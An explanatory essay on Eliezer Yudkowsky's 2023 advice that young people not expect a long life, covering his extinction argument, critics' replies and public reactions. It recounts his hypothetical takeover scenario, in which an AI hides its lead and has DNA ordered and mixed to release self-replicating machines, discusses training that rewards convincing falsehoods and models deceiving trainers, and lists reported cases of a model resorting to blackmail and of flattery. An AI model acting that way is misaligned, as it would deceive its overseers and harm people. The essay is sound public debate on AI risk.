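# Yudkowsky's advice to young people: "Don't expect it to be a long life"

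## Who was speaking, and why did he expect a short future?

Eliezer Yudkowsky is an American writer and AI researcher who has argued for about two decades that AI smarter than humans will probably kill everyone. On 30 March 2023 the podcaster Lex Fridman released a long conversation with him, and near its end Fridman asked what advice he had for young people. Yudkowsky told them not to expect a long life. He meant this literally, basing it on a forecast that he spent much of that spring explaining in public.

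Yudkowsky was 43 at the time. He grew up in an Orthodox Jewish family in Chicago, left school in the eighth grade because of chronic health problems, and then taught himself. In 2000 he co-founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that works on the dangers of advanced AI. In 2009 he started LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI. His influence extends well beyond his followers. The philosopher Nick Bostrom drew on his work for the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, and a leading university textbook on AI discusses his proposals.

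Fridman is a computer scientist at MIT who began his podcast in 2018 with a narrow focus on AI and later widened it to politics, sport and the arts. The show had about 3.6 million subscribers in early 2024. Glasp's *Eliezer Yudkowsky* (2023), a machine-made summary page, lists an undated count of 1.8 million YouTube views for the Yudkowsky episode. According to the outline on the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Eliezer Yudkowsky* page, the advice starts at three hours and eleven minutes and lasts about five minutes. By then, anyone listening from the beginning had heard about fifty minutes on how AI might kill us and a shorter discussion of when it might happen.

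### The interviews of early 2023

Bankless, a podcast about cryptocurrency, came first, on 20 February. Its hosts had planned to start from ChatGPT, then about three months old, but ended up warning their listeners about the episode. In the *Full Transcript*, Yudkowsky says ChatGPT itself posed no danger because it was not smart enough to do anything really wrong. He hoped the technology would stall there, or one generation later, and that a ten-year "AI winter" would follow, but he did not predict this. He thought so much money was going into the field that even if investors wasted 99% of it, the rest would probably be enough to make progress.

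OpenAI released GPT-4 three weeks later, and it shifted his expectations. He told another interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, that the model had in some ways gone a bit further than he had thought this kind of system could, and that he didn't know what GPT-5 would be like.

On 29 March he made the case in TIME magazine. An open letter had just asked AI laboratories for a six-month pause in training anything more powerful than GPT-4. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, Yudkowsky (2023) wrote that this was better than nothing, but that he had not signed because the letter asked for too little. He wanted an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armies. Under his proposal, states would shut down the large GPU clusters (the banks of specialised chips that companies use to train AI models), cap the computing power anyone could use for training,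 lower the cap as methods improved, and be willing to bomb a rogue data centre.

Fridman's episode came out the next day. Yudkowsky recorded the Patel conversation at almost the same time, although it was released in April, so it is a good guide to what he believed when Fridman's episode came out. He told Patel that he had assumed no government would adopt such a ban, but he wrote the article anyway because friends kept reporting that people outside the tech industry found the idea quite sensible. He still did not expect a ban, and he told Patel, "I think we are all going to die."

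### Why he expects extinction

Yudkowsky's forecast concerns superintelligence, an AI that outperforms any human, and human civilisation as a whole, at essentially every mental task. On the Bankless podcast, he compared its advantage over humanity to the chess engine Stockfish's advantage over a human player. Stockfish may not find the perfect move, but any move you chose instead would be worse.

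He argued that companies were improving what AI can do much faster than anyone was improving alignment, which means making an AI pursue the aims its makers intend. In a passage of the TIME article that SurvivalBlog reprinted, he wrote that capabilities were "running vastly, vastly ahead" of alignment, and even of anyone's understanding of what happens inside these systems. The field had taken more than sixty years to get from the first idea of AI to the systems of 2023. He thought that making superhuman AI safe, merely in the sense that it doesn't kill literally everyone, could easily take at least half as long, which is far longer than the proposed six-month pause.

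The gap matters more because Yudkowsky thinks ordinary training does not produce even roughly the aims people hoped for. Engineers do not write a chatbot's aims into it. In the systems of 2023, a model first learned to predict human text. People then rated its answers, and further training made the highly rated ones more likely. But raters can only reward what looks right to them, so a convincing false answer can be rated as highly as a true one. False answers also get harder to catch as the system becomes cleverer than its raters. The process therefore selects for approval, and favours truth only as far as the raters can recognise it.

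He also does not take an AI's friendly conversation as a sign that its aims are friendly. Patel suggested that a model raised on human writing might end up with something like human psychology. Yudkowsky answered that an actor who plays a character does not become the character. In his view, a system that can predict every kind of person on the internet is something alien that has learned to imitate all of them, rather than an average of those people. He granted that training on human text might make a good outcome ten times more likely, but this did not reassure him because he put the starting chance so close to zero.

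Yudkowsky argues that an AI with strange aims would kill people because most aims, if a powerful enough system pursues them hard enough, are best served by a world without people. For an AI whose only goal is to predict text accurately, the best world is the one with the most predictable text, and he told Patel that this world does not contain humans. His standard precedent for aims going astray is evolution. Natural selection favoured humans who spread their genes, but it produced creatures who like sex and ice cream and who invented contraception as soon as they were clever enough.

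Yudkowsky argues that engineers can't rely on learning from failures, as they did when early aeroplanes crashed, because alignment has a "first critical try", the first attempt to align an AI able to kill everyone. Methods tested on weaker systems must then work on a stronger one, and if they fail, nobody is left to correct the mistake.

He gave the Bankless hosts an example of how AI could kill everyone. A laboratory gets a large investment or a new algorithm, and its AI becomes good enough to build the next AI, which gives it an enormous technological lead. The AI keeps this secret. It emails instructions to a company that synthesises DNA and proteins, pays an unsuspecting person to mix the contents of the parcels, and so obtains microscopic machines that multiply in the open air. A few days later, everyone on Earth dies in the same second. He said this was the plan he could come up with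 himself, and that something smarter might think of a better one. His argument therefore depends much less on the biology than on whether an AI could build up a decisive lead without anyone noticing in time.

### Sure of the outcome, vague about the date

Yudkowsky wrote in TIME that if somebody builds a superhumanly smart AI under anything like the circumstances of 2023, everyone dying is "the obvious thing that would happen". BusinessWorld's *The aliens have landed, and we created them* (2023) quoted the line as an unusually arresting prediction of doom.

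He made much weaker claims about timing. He told Patel that it had been very hard to predict how quickly larger models gain abilities, and he put better than even odds on GPT-5 not ending the world. GPT-5 was released in August 2025, and newer models have since replaced it. When asked on Bankless where things stood, he answered with the old joke that predictions are hard, especially about the future.

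Yudkowsky's prediction of a short life for today's young people therefore rests on two claims: that someone will build a superintelligence while they are still young or middle-aged, and that it will kill everyone. He argued at length for the second claim, but his evidence for the first was mainly the pace of AI progress and investment. This is less of a weakness than it may seem, since a twenty-year-old could lose most of a normal lifespan to a catastrophe at any point in the next two or three decades. The prediction also depends on his being right that nobody would stop superintelligence from being built.

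### What critics answered

Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher who put the chance of doom at around 5%, responded to the Bankless interview claim by claim within weeks. His most telling objection is that people who train AI models are much better placed to shape their models' values than evolution was to shape ours. Natural selection could not reward our ancestors for caring about genetic fitness, because they had no such concept, and it could not punish a taste for ice cream before ice cream existed. Human values, by contrast, appear throughout an AI model's training data, and a trainer who sees an unwanted tendency can adjust the network directly. Evolution could only act through the genome, which sets up a learning process but does not control it afterward.

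Pope also expected existing alignment methods to work on new kinds of system, because most past advances had been compatible with them. Yudkowsky had said that wherever he was wrong about alignment, the problem would probably turn out to be even harder than he thought, since engineering projects rarely prove easier than planned. Pope argued that someone who learns he has misjudged a problem he considers nearly hopeless should instead move towards thinking it easier. He noted that neural networks had worked far better than Yudkowsky once expected.

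Yudkowsky gave a reply of sorts in his conversation with Patel, though he did not address it to Pope. He agreed that the systems of 2023 were not smart enough for deep scheming. But he worried that predicting clever, self-reflective people eventually requires a system that can reflect and plan for itself, and he thought nobody should trust such a system to use all of that ability only for imitation. He admitted that part of this argument was "not airtight logic". He and Pope mainly disagree about how much people can infer about stronger models from the good behaviour of weaker ones.

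The same dispute returned in September 2025, when Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book-length version of the case. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, complained that the book contains almost no evidence. The chapter on why AIs would turn out misaligned has a dialogue between two aliens of about 800 words, a longer story about an invented company and, they wrote, "effectively zero empirical research". The closest thing to data they found was a list of six cases in the online appendix, including Claude Opus 4 resorting to blackmail, ChatGPT flattering users after an update, and Grok calling itself "MechaHitler". Yudkowsky and Soares present these as signs of alien drives. Barnett and colleagues answer that blackmail, flattery and antisemitism are thoroughly human, and that a theory with no testable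 predictions about today's models cannot be shown wrong.

They also dispute the idea of a "first critical try". They argue that there is a long middle stretch between a harmless AI and an all-powerful one, during which people can watch for problems and fix them. They compare this to Microsoft, which is too powerful for anyone to simply switch off but too weak to conquer the world. They say language models became much more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 because OpenAI released them, saw what went wrong, and fixed it.

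The three critics have a stake in the matter, though that doesn't make their argument bad. They founded Mechanize, an AI company, and they open their essay by acknowledging that people accuse them of helping to destroy the world through their work.

Yudkowsky and Soares had anticipated some of this criticism. They wrote that a chatbot's assurances that it is friendly are weak evidence, because its makers trained it repeatedly until it gave them. They also argued that a slow transition would not help, just as if you enslave young dragons, it hardly matters how fast they grow up. In comments on the essay, readers who defended the book added that some failures, such as a model deliberately deceiving its trainers, may not appear until models are capable enough to manage them, so people can only argue from principle beforehand. Another reader pointed out that human-like drives are not reassuring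 either, since a selfish human with superhuman intelligence would be dangerous.

Barnett and colleagues seem right that the book relies on parables, and the long intermediate period is a real problem for the idea that AI will advance in a single leap. But people can only patch faults they notice, and success in correcting models that could not have resisted is weak evidence about models that could. Their essay gives good reason to doubt that extinction is close to certain, but much weaker reason to think it very unlikely.

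### Can his forecasts be trusted?

Most people cannot judge these arguments for themselves and have to decide how much to trust Yudkowsky. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, raised this problem in 2022, after Yudkowsky wrote a gloomy post that seemed to move many readers without offering substantial new arguments. It seemed to Garfinkel that a dramatic and confident prediction about technology had guided Yudkowsky's work at every stage of his career, and that the earlier predictions had turned out wrong or overconfident. In his late teens and early twenties, for instance, Yudkowsky thought nanotechnology would probably kill everyone within a decade. Garfinkel found this strikingly similar to the present forecast, and concluded that Yudkowsky's estimates deserve no more weight than those of other established researchers.

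Garfinkel described his own examples as cherry-picked, and later conceded that he had not done enough to weigh them against Yudkowsky's successes. One critic of the post replied that anyone who works on a new subject will have a mixed record, and that people with cleaner records have mostly avoided big claims. This reply has some merit. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 blog post named after the book, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson recalled that around 2008 he and most of his colleagues considered Yudkowsky's worries "comically premature", though few would say so now.

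However, someone who recognises a danger early can still misjudge its size. Even some of Yudkowsky's defenders in the Garfinkel discussion thought he was overconfident. One of them rated him the best person in the world to listen to on AI risk between about 2004 and 2014, but still advised readers to move towards his view without adopting his numbers, which seems sensible.

### Where he stands now

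Yudkowsky has not become more optimistic about the technical problem of alignment. Harlan (2024), in *MIRI's April 2024 Newsletter*, reported that MIRI had become "increasingly pessimistic" about solving it in time, but somewhat more hopeful that governments might agree to halt frontier AI for a long while. MIRI attributed this "glimmer of hope" to the public debate that followed ChatGPT, and made policy and public communication its priority.

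The 2025 book takes the same position. Ethics Unwrapped, a University of Texas site, quotes its central claim that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current techniques, everyone on Earth will die. The site also quotes the book as saying that "the situation is not hopeless", since nobody has built superintelligence yet. In *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, a page on the book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares explain that the title does not express complete certainty. They mean it as you would mean "You'll die!" if you shouted it at a friend about to drink poison. As of 2026, Yudkowsky is still a research fellow at MIRI, and the book remains the fullest statement of his case.

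## What did the whole answer say?

Fridman asked on behalf of listeners in high school and college who were trying to work out what to do with their careers and their lives. Yudkowsky's first words, on the Lex Fridman Podcast, were "Don't expect it to be a long life." He told them not to put their happiness into the future, because the future was probably not very long any more, and he added that nobody knows the day or the hour. That took only a few sentences. He spent most of the next five minutes on what a young person could do if he turned out to be wrong. (On YouTube the exchange comes a few minutes earlier than in the official outline, because the video lasts just under three hours and eighteen minutes and the audio version of the Lex Fridman Podcast lasts three hours and twenty-two.)

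The reference to the day and the hour comes from the Gospel of Matthew, where Jesus warns his followers that they cannot know when he will return. He has just taught them to stay prepared, with a parable about bridesmaids who run out of lamp oil because the groom comes late. Yudkowsky may only have wanted a familiar phrase for an unknown date. Still, the allusion suits an answer that soon turned to being ready, and it matches his refusal elsewhere to say when superintelligence would arrive. He also qualified his prediction of a short future with "probably."

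These opening sentences contain a forecast and advice against putting your happiness into the future. That advice is narrower than "live for today". Ten years of training would go against it for a student who hates the work and endures it only for the life she'll have at forty, but not for one who likes the work. Yudkowsky didn't tell anyone to leave school, spend their savings or give up on having children.

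### "I intend to go down fighting"

Fridman then asked whether young people who wanted to hope for a longer future had a fight worth having. "I intend to go down fighting," Yudkowsky replied, but he hardly knew how he himself should fight and had trouble saying what it meant for anyone else. He said that he tries to think painful thoughts, and that what to tell the children was a pretty painful one.

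He had said something similar a few weeks earlier, in a follow-up session to the Bankless interview. In the *Transcript*, someone asked him about giving up hope without giving up the fight, and he answered that you go on pursuing mediocre ideas until the world ends. So "fighting" meant continuing to work on plans he thought would probably fail.

Yudkowsky could offer an attitude, telling Fridman that he was trying to be ready to be wrong in a way that left a bit of hope, and that he was actively looking for such a mistake. He had recently been wrong in the other direction, by underestimating GPT-4. Earlier in the Lex Fridman Podcast episode, he said he was now trying to get ahead of events by asking what he would be wrong about next.

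His advice to the young follows from this. Suppose, for illustration, that a student thinks there is a 90% chance that Yudkowsky is right and that nothing she does will change the outcome. She can then affect only what happens in the other 10% of cases, so she should prepare for those, even though she doesn't expect them.

Yudkowsky could be wrong in several ways that call for different preparation. If the public reacted more strongly than he expected, or the research proved easier, there would be urgent work for people who were ready. If superintelligence was never a threat, the student would mainly need an ordinary education and career. Yudkowsky discussed the first two possibilities but said almost nothing about the third.

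### What a public outcry would be for

Fridman raised the idea of a great public outcry, which Yudkowsky said was not quite how he expected things to go. In his view, people had spent two decades dismissing the problem or putting it off, without ever committing serious money and effort to it. But if an outcry did come, he thought the only remotely useful thing to do with it was to shut down the large GPU clusters. He said it was too late to rush through decades of work at the last minute, and he doubted that any amount of money could make alignment research catch up at the current pace.

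In his TIME article, Yudkowsky had also called for immediate agreements between countries, so that forbidden work could not move abroad, and for governments to track every GPU sold. Without tracking, a company could close one data centre and assemble the same chips somewhere else. The outcry he thought would be useful therefore went far beyond a general demand that AI companies be more careful.

A shutdown would only delay the danger, and someone would still have to solve alignment. Yudkowsky therefore paired it with a crash programme to raise human intelligence, stressing that he meant biological enhancement without AI. People much cleverer than today's researchers might solve the problem where they could not. He gave no method or timetable. If the programme worked by changing embryos, the first people it produced would need about twenty years to grow up, so the shutdown would have to last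 at least that long.

Yudkowsky would trust a superhumanly clever person more than a superhumanly clever machine because, as he told Fridman, humans start out in the only frame that has ever produced niceness. People have emotions without being taught them, as he had pointed out earlier on the Lex Fridman Podcast, while engineers training an AI have no such foundation to build on. An enhanced human would still have a human brain, with the capacity for kindness that usually comes with it.

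The argument is reasonable as a comparison, but it doesn't show that enhanced people would be safe. Human brains come with selfishness too. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, Yudkowsky himself gave the example of the "new Soviet man", the selfless citizen the Soviet Union failed to create because people stayed selfish whatever the state taught them. A small group far cleverer than everyone else could do great harm if its members cared mostly about themselves. Yudkowsky claimed only that a smart and kind human is a plausible goal, and that a smart and kind AI built with the methods of 2023 is a much less plausible one.

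### Recycling cardboard

After describing what an outcry could achieve, Yudkowsky immediately warned against concluding from the conversation that everything will be all right if people just join in mass action. He compared that message to campaigns that tell people the world is ending and they must recycle, and that we can all live happily ever after if everybody does their part with the cardboard. In this case, he said, everybody would recycle their cardboard and then end up dead.

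Yudkowsky thinks that a partial effort on AI is close to useless, like half a dam across a river. Recycling is different, because half a town can save about half the cardboard even if the neighbours don't join in. Yudkowsky said that most of what a few people can do by trying hard just means that everyone dies a little later. For example, suppose superintelligence is ten years away and it would take thirty years to learn how to make it safe. A campaign that delays it by two years gives everyone two more years, but they still die when it arrives.

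He also worried that politicians might answer an outcry with a safe measure that inconvenienced nobody, and that everyone would then die anyway. He wanted people to see that they were going to die and to do something else instead, even if it was costly and well outside what politicians then considered possible. If that happened, he said, somebody in high school could be ready to be part of it.

It would be unfair to call Yudkowsky's answer a case against protest, since he names joining the outcry as one of the things a student might do.

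He may have understated the value of small delays. His point about dying a little later holds if both dates are fixed, but he readily admitted that nobody knows either one. If the safety work might take anywhere from five years to fifty, each extra year adds some chance that it finishes in time, so even a delay that would probably fail could be worth a lot of effort. Two more years of life for eight billion people would also be a large benefit, even if they all died afterwards.

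### Advice for the gifted

Yudkowsky had separate suggestions for a few exceptional students. A brilliant young physicist could go into interpretability, the study of what happens inside a trained AI model. Someone even smarter could work on alignment problems where it is harder to tell whether an answer is right.

Yudkowsky ranked interpretability and alignment by how easily people can check the work. A researcher who claims to have found a mechanism inside a network can test the claim by predicting what the network will do or by switching that part off. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, he had recommended funding interpretability because funders could at least measure progress. Much alignment work can't be tested this way. He said outsiders already struggle to tell which expert has the better argument, and gave as an example his own long disagreement with Paul Christiano, another leading alignment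 researcher. Someone who goes into alignment has to be able to notice her own mistakes, because possibly nobody else will.

Yudkowsky recommended this work without much hope. Researchers can read every number inside a model such as GPT-3, but he told Fridman that we know vastly more about the human brain's architecture than about such a model's. One of interpretability's best-known discoveries was the "induction head", a small mechanism that detects repeated text. If "Harry" came before "Potter" earlier on the page, it makes "Potter" more likely the next time "Harry" appears. Yudkowsky thought that programmers could have built this by hand decades earlier, and that interpretability had so far found nothing about intelligence that people didn't know in 2006. He guessed that if half of today's physicists gave up subjects like string theory for this work, they might understand transformers,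 the type of neural network behind modern chatbots, in thirty or forty years.

If Yudkowsky's own forecast is right, the physicist would probably finish too late. The suggestion makes sense only as part of the same conditional advice, since it would help only if a shutdown added decades or the work went much faster than he expected. He also gave students no way to tell which group they belonged to, so a student who overrates herself could spend years on alignment work that is wrong in ways she can't see.

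Yudkowsky ended by returning to the ordinary high school student. He advised them mostly to be ready to help if he was wrong about something, and otherwise not to put their happiness into the far future, because it probably doesn't exist. At the start he had said only "the future". "The far future" is more exact, and it leaves a seventeen-year-old free to look forward to next summer or to university. Fridman told him it was beautiful that he was looking for ways to be wrong. Yudkowsky answered that this was a very basic competence, and that it wasn't a good sign for the world if he deserved a compliment for it.

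### What "long" meant to him

The next chapter, labeled "Mortality" in the Lex Fridman Podcast outline, lasts less than two minutes. Fridman asked Yudkowsky whether he was afraid of death, and Yudkowsky said he thought so. Fridman then suggested that the finiteness of human life has a kind of power. Yudkowsky disagreed, saying he had grown up on books that treated death as a problem for technology to solve.

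Podcast Mentions' *Lex Fridman Podcast #368* lists two of the books. Ed Regis's *Great Mambo Chicken and the Transhuman Condition* is a journalist's account of scientists who hoped to freeze the dead, settle space and copy minds into computers. Eric Drexler's *Engines of Creation* describes molecular machines that could repair the body cell by cell, among many other uses. The third book, *Mind Children* by the roboticist Hans Moravec, imagines people moving their minds into machines. Yudkowsky read these when he was about twelve. He told Fridman that he never thought he was supposed to die after eighty years. He expected everyone to live happily ever after in a transhumanist future, where technology has freed people from ageing and other biological limits.

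Yudkowsky meant that today's teenagers would probably die well before old age, along with everyone else. He said that the future itself was probably short, spoke of everybody ending up dead, and found the subject painful to raise with children. None of this fits the reading that by "a long life" he meant centuries, and was only telling young people not to expect more than the usual eighty years.

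His upbringing helps explain why he went straight from lifespan to happiness. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, an essay about his younger self, Yudkowsky recalls that his "technophilia" taught him to treasure the Future far more than his own life. He always wore a seat belt because he understood that he could die. But he once extended a teenager's sense of immortality to the whole species. He thought the Future was indestructible, and he did not feel in his gut that nature was allowed to kill him. When he told young people not to put their happiness into the future, he was warning them against something he had done himself for years.

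Yudkowsky did not think a short life was worthless. A life doesn't have to be finite to have meaning, he said on the Lex Fridman Podcast; it "just has to be life". He said this to defend very long lives, but it applies equally to short ones. Later in the interview, he added that meaning comes from what people value, and that nobody will find it written on a stone tablet somewhere in the cosmos. If so, the years a young person gets are worth having in themselves, even if the far future never comes.

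## How was the line detached, and how did people react?

There is little evidence of how the line spread on its own. There is no documented viral clip, and the clearest example of a shortened version is an undated, machine-made summary of the Lex Fridman Podcast episode by a service called TwinMind. People may have shared the line more than this suggests, since short videos and social media posts are hard to search, but there is no good basis for calling it a viral quotation.

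TwinMind's summary quotes the line exactly. It also includes his warning about happiness and his suggestion to be ready to help if he is wrong, which makes it fairer than the quotation alone. But it leaves out "probably" and attaches "far future", which he said only at the end, to his opening words. His remark about going down fighting is in a separate list about his personal philosophy. The GPU shutdown and the programme to make humans smarter are listed under possible solutions, far from the question about young people that prompted him to discuss them.

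The line is also easy to isolate because the official outline of the Lex Fridman Podcast episode gives the advice its own chapter. Listeners who skip to that chapter miss three hours of argument but can still hear the rest of the answer. Someone who reads only the eight words can't tell what Yudkowsky expects to cut life short.

The advice doesn't seem to have struck Yudkowsky's own community as news. Nobody commented on it in a long LessWrong discussion of the episode. Listeners complained that Fridman kept changing the subject just as Yudkowsky was building to a point, and they argued over Yudkowsky's thought experiment about a fast-thinking human trapped in a box by slow aliens. One listener considered Yudkowsky selfless, since nobody would be left to praise him if he turned out to be right. Another answered that his radical view had brought him influence he would never have had with a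 mainstream one.

### The Bankless hosts

The strongest recorded reactions are to Yudkowsky's pessimism in general, and some came before Fridman's episode. Bankless released *We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky* (2023) more than five weeks earlier, and the hosts wrote in its description that the conversation had sent them into an existential crisis.

Ryan Sean Adams said in the introduction that the interview had left him shaken. He appreciated Yudkowsky's honesty the way a patient might appreciate a doctor's honesty about a terminal illness. Only partly joking, he asked his co-host, David Hoffman, for counselling. Hoffman said he tends to hear such things and get on with his life. In a follow-up session, Hoffman passed on a listener's guess that the two reacted differently because Adams had children and Hoffman did not.

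Adams's distress was real, but it isn't evidence that the forecast is right or wrong. He said that he didn't know enough to disagree and that he came away wanting to refute some of what he had heard. His reaction does show how hard it is to predict the effect of a message like this, since two friends heard the same words and only one of them was badly shaken.

### The comparison with Paul Ehrlich

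The day after Fridman's episode, McKenzie (2023) published a more hostile response, *Is AI Fear this Century's Overpopulation Scare?*, which compared Yudkowsky with Paul Ehrlich, the Stanford biologist whose 1968 book *The Population Bomb* predicted mass famine. McKenzie was reacting to the TIME article and did not mention the advice to young people, but one of the Ehrlich quotations comes close to that advice. Ehrlich wrote that most of the people who would die in the greatest cataclysm in history had already been born. The world's population has since grown from three and a half billion to more than eight billion, and the famines he predicted never came, because farming became much more productive.

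McKenzie also quotes Yudkowsky's earlier remark that children conceived in 2022 had "a fair chance" of living to see kindergarten. Those children will start kindergarten around 2028. Even then the remark will be hard to judge, because a fair chance of living also allows for a substantial chance of dying.

According to McKenzie, both Ehrlich and Yudkowsky are fatalists who leave people nothing to do but wait for death. This describes Yudkowsky poorly, since he had just asked governments to track every GPU and bomb rogue data centres, demands that McKenzie quotes in the same article. McKenzie's main worry is that people will act on Yudkowsky's warnings. Ehrlich's ideas encouraged forced sterilisation in India and the one-child policy in China, and McKenzie fears that if AI is held back, people will die whom new drugs could have saved. A false alarm can do that kind of harm, but only if people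 act on it.

Yudkowsky had already answered this type of comparison in the Bankless follow-up, when Adams asked about listeners who dismissed him as a doomer. If all you know is that people once wrongly predicted nuclear weapons would destroy the world, a rule from the mathematician Laplace puts the chance that AI will destroy it at one in three. The rule adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record, so a single real failure makes one success in three cases. Yudkowsky said that to make a better estimate you have to study how each technology works, and that you can't learn this by psychoanalysing the people who issue the warnings. Nobody profits from starting a small nuclear war, whereas AI companies profit from each more powerful model until, in his view, one of those models kills everybody.

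Ehrlich's failure seems a good reason to ask for strong evidence from anyone who predicts catastrophe, but it doesn't show whether AI is safe. Farmers had decades to respond to rising demand, one harvest at a time, and Yudkowsky's central argument is that AI would not allow such a gradual response. McKenzie makes a stronger point in asking how long the world would have to survive before Yudkowsky admitted he was wrong. Yudkowsky's remark to Fridman implies a rough deadline, since someone who was seventeen in 2023 will turn eighty in 2086. If most of that generation grows old, he was wrong, but by then it will be too late for the answer to help them plan their lives.

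### "Death with Dignity"

People had already been arguing for a year about whether Yudkowsky demoralises others when he spoke to Fridman. On 1 April 2022 he published a LessWrong post announcing that MIRI had adopted a new strategy, "Death with Dignity". He thought humanity's chance of survival was so small that doubling it would still leave it near zero, and he expected people to find it hard to keep working for such a small improvement. He suggested that they aim instead to help humanity die with slightly more dignity.

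Yudkowsky defined dignity mathematically as humanity's log odds of survival. The odds are the chance of surviving divided by the chance of dying, and each doubling of the odds adds one "bit" of dignity. Going from a 0.1% chance of survival to 0.2% adds about one bit, as does going from 50% to 67%. Someone who thinks extinction is nearly certain can still use this scale to tell which of two projects is better, even if neither changes the percentage much.

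The post's April Fools' Day date made some readers wonder whether Yudkowsky was joking. A colleague at MIRI explained, in a comment that Yudkowsky approved, that the post gave his honest views apart from the title and a closing answer about April Fools' Day. The colleague added that MIRI had not given up on reducing the risk. In the post itself, Yudkowsky imagined someone asking whether dying with dignity meant accepting death and no longer fighting, and answered, "Don't be ridiculous."

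The post also contains an early version of what he told Fridman's young listeners. He advised readers not to set their hearts on surviving, or invest all their emotion in a reward they probably wouldn't get. He also warned against picking one convenient way he might be wrong and living as if it were true. He thought the people who might save the world would be those who faced the bad news and were in a position to use unexpected good news when it came. This explains why he later told students to be ready in case he was wrong about "something", without naming a mistake for them to bet on.

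Many readers still took the slogan as resignation. *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, a reply on the same forum, accepted the strategy but called the slogan demotivating and depressing. Its writer noted that a web search for "dying with dignity" brings up terminally ill patients who choose to end their lives, and preferred an expression from the card game Magic: The Gathering. A player who knows she will probably lose "plays to her outs" by planning around the few cards that could still win her the game.

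Commenters objected that a card player knows what is left in the deck, but nobody knows all the ways AI could turn out well. Someone who wrongly believes there is only one way out might do something reckless to take it. The objection is a good one, though it applies more to the card metaphor than to the complaint about Yudkowsky's tone.

The reply's writer had just spoken to a leading alignment researcher who had lost some motivation because of Yudkowsky's constant message that every plan would fail. The writer was unsure how large the effect was, and one unnamed researcher is too little evidence to tell. One reader of the original post said it had brought them to tears. Others said it had finally persuaded them to work on alignment, because they no longer felt they could leave the problem to the experts. Another critic of Yudkowsky complained that many people now expect to die before forty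 because they trust him, and that this can't be good for their mental health.

That last worry is plausible, but these are individual reports from people who chose to post, so they can't show how common either response is. People who are quietly frightened may be the least likely to write about it. There was at least enough distress for others to organise help. *Mental Health and the Alignment Problem*, a list of resources updated in the month after Fridman's episode came out, notes that many people had shared their ways of coping with doom after "Death with Dignity" set off much discussion.

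### Was he preaching despair?

Yudkowsky despaired in the sense that he expected failure, but he had not stopped trying. In the Bankless follow-up, he compared the hope that somebody would solve alignment in time to the hope that a patient's body will suddenly fight off stage-four cancer, which can happen but usually doesn't. In the same answer, he said that this hope was "all that I'm pursuing". His line about working on mediocre ideas until the world ends is also from that session.

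In the 2022 post, Yudkowsky wrote that he had burned himself out to some degree when the odds looked better, and that he was now trying a little less hard and being a little kinder to himself. This gives some support to those who think his outlook saps effort, including his own. But he did not stop trying, as his public campaign the following year shows.

In his December 2025 essay *Eliezer's Unteachable Methods of Sanity*, Yudkowsky refuses to act like a tortured prophet. Journalists often ask him how he is coping with the end of the world. He thinks most of them want a story about a loudly tortured soul, a character he finds clichéd as an author. He also thinks people who break down over the end of the world are making it about themselves. His example is Robert Oppenheimer, who infuriated President Truman by telling him of his remorse over the atomic bomb, and Yudkowsky sides with Truman.

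His remaining method is simply to decide to stay sane. He refuses to tell himself that a breakdown would be the natural response, since he thinks people do some foolish things mainly because they expect to. He doubted that any of this would work for other people. He did not claim that anyone can think away pain, and he wrote that medication is probably the better answer when the problem is brain chemistry. Yudkowsky calls sanity a "skill issue" to offer hope that people can learn it, and he says nobody should feel bad for not having learned it yet.

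The friend who had asked for the essay said that this attitude had helped him to be less melodramatic. Other readers wanted more. One pointed out that a person whose sense of meaning depends on leaving a mark on the world won't know what to do if the world is about to end, and keeping calm doesn't solve that. Someone replied with a minimum plan, which was to stay still and die quietly until you think of something better. This may be better than panicking, but it would give a frightened teenager little comfort. Another commenter asked whether Yudkowsky was still working towards a good outcome and, if so, what the plan was.

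The critics' best case rests on the full Fridman answer, which is bleak even unedited. It begins and ends with a warning about a short future, and much of the middle depends on a public outcry that Yudkowsky didn't expect. A seventeen-year-old who listened to all five minutes could come away more frightened than someone who had read only the first line.

The short version is also accurate about his forecast, so it is fair to quote the opening words to show how pessimistic he was. In the Bankless follow-up, Hoffman asked whether it was futile to imagine a future for humanity beyond thirty years or so. Yudkowsky, though usually cautious about dates, said that thirty years seemed unlikely to him. By that forecast, a seventeen-year-old would probably not live to forty-seven.

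Quoting the line to show that Yudkowsky told young people to give up is unfair, because the shortened quotation omits "probably", his intention to go down fighting and his request that students be ready to help. Including the request would leave the quotation just as grim about the future, but would make clear that he was not advising them to do nothing.

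## Is it good advice for a young person?

Yudkowsky gave everyone the same advice, but how good it is depends on which forecast a young person accepts. Suppose she will live another sixty years unless AI kills her first. The forecasts below are illustrations with easy arithmetic, and nobody has proposed them as estimates.

| Forecast | Average years left | Chance of enjoying a benefit 40 years away |
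|---|---|---|
| A steady danger of about 6.7% a year, which gives even odds of surviving each decade | about 14 | 6% |
| A single 50% danger within the next ten years, and none afterwards | about 32 | 50% |
| A single 10% danger within the next ten years, and none afterwards | about 54 | 90% |

Under the steady danger, her chance of being alive halves every ten years, so after forty years it is about 6%. For the single 50% danger, the average of 32 years is a little misleading, because nobody's remaining life would be close to 32 years. Half the people in her position would die within ten years and the other half would get all sixty, so a plan made for the average would suit none of them.

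"Don't expect it to be a long life" is good advice under the steady danger, which leaves a young person less than a 2% chance of living the full sixty years. At a 10% risk, the advice is wrong. At 50%, she can't count on either a long life or a short one.

Yudkowsky's own forecast was about as bleak as the steady danger. In *AI: Practical Advice for the Worried* (2023), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz summed it up roughly as follows: AI that matches humans across the board could come very soon, seems inevitable by 2050 unless civilisation collapses, and would almost certainly kill everyone. If this AI is equally likely to arrive in any year up to 2050, someone who was seventeen in 2023 had thirteen or fourteen years left on average, and almost no chance of living to see a benefit forty years away.

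The advice about happiness makes sense even under a much less extreme forecast. A student who postpones everything she enjoys until she is forty loses all of it if she dies first, and even a 10% chance of that is a good reason not to postpone it. She also gains little by waiting, since an evening with friends barely affects her career.

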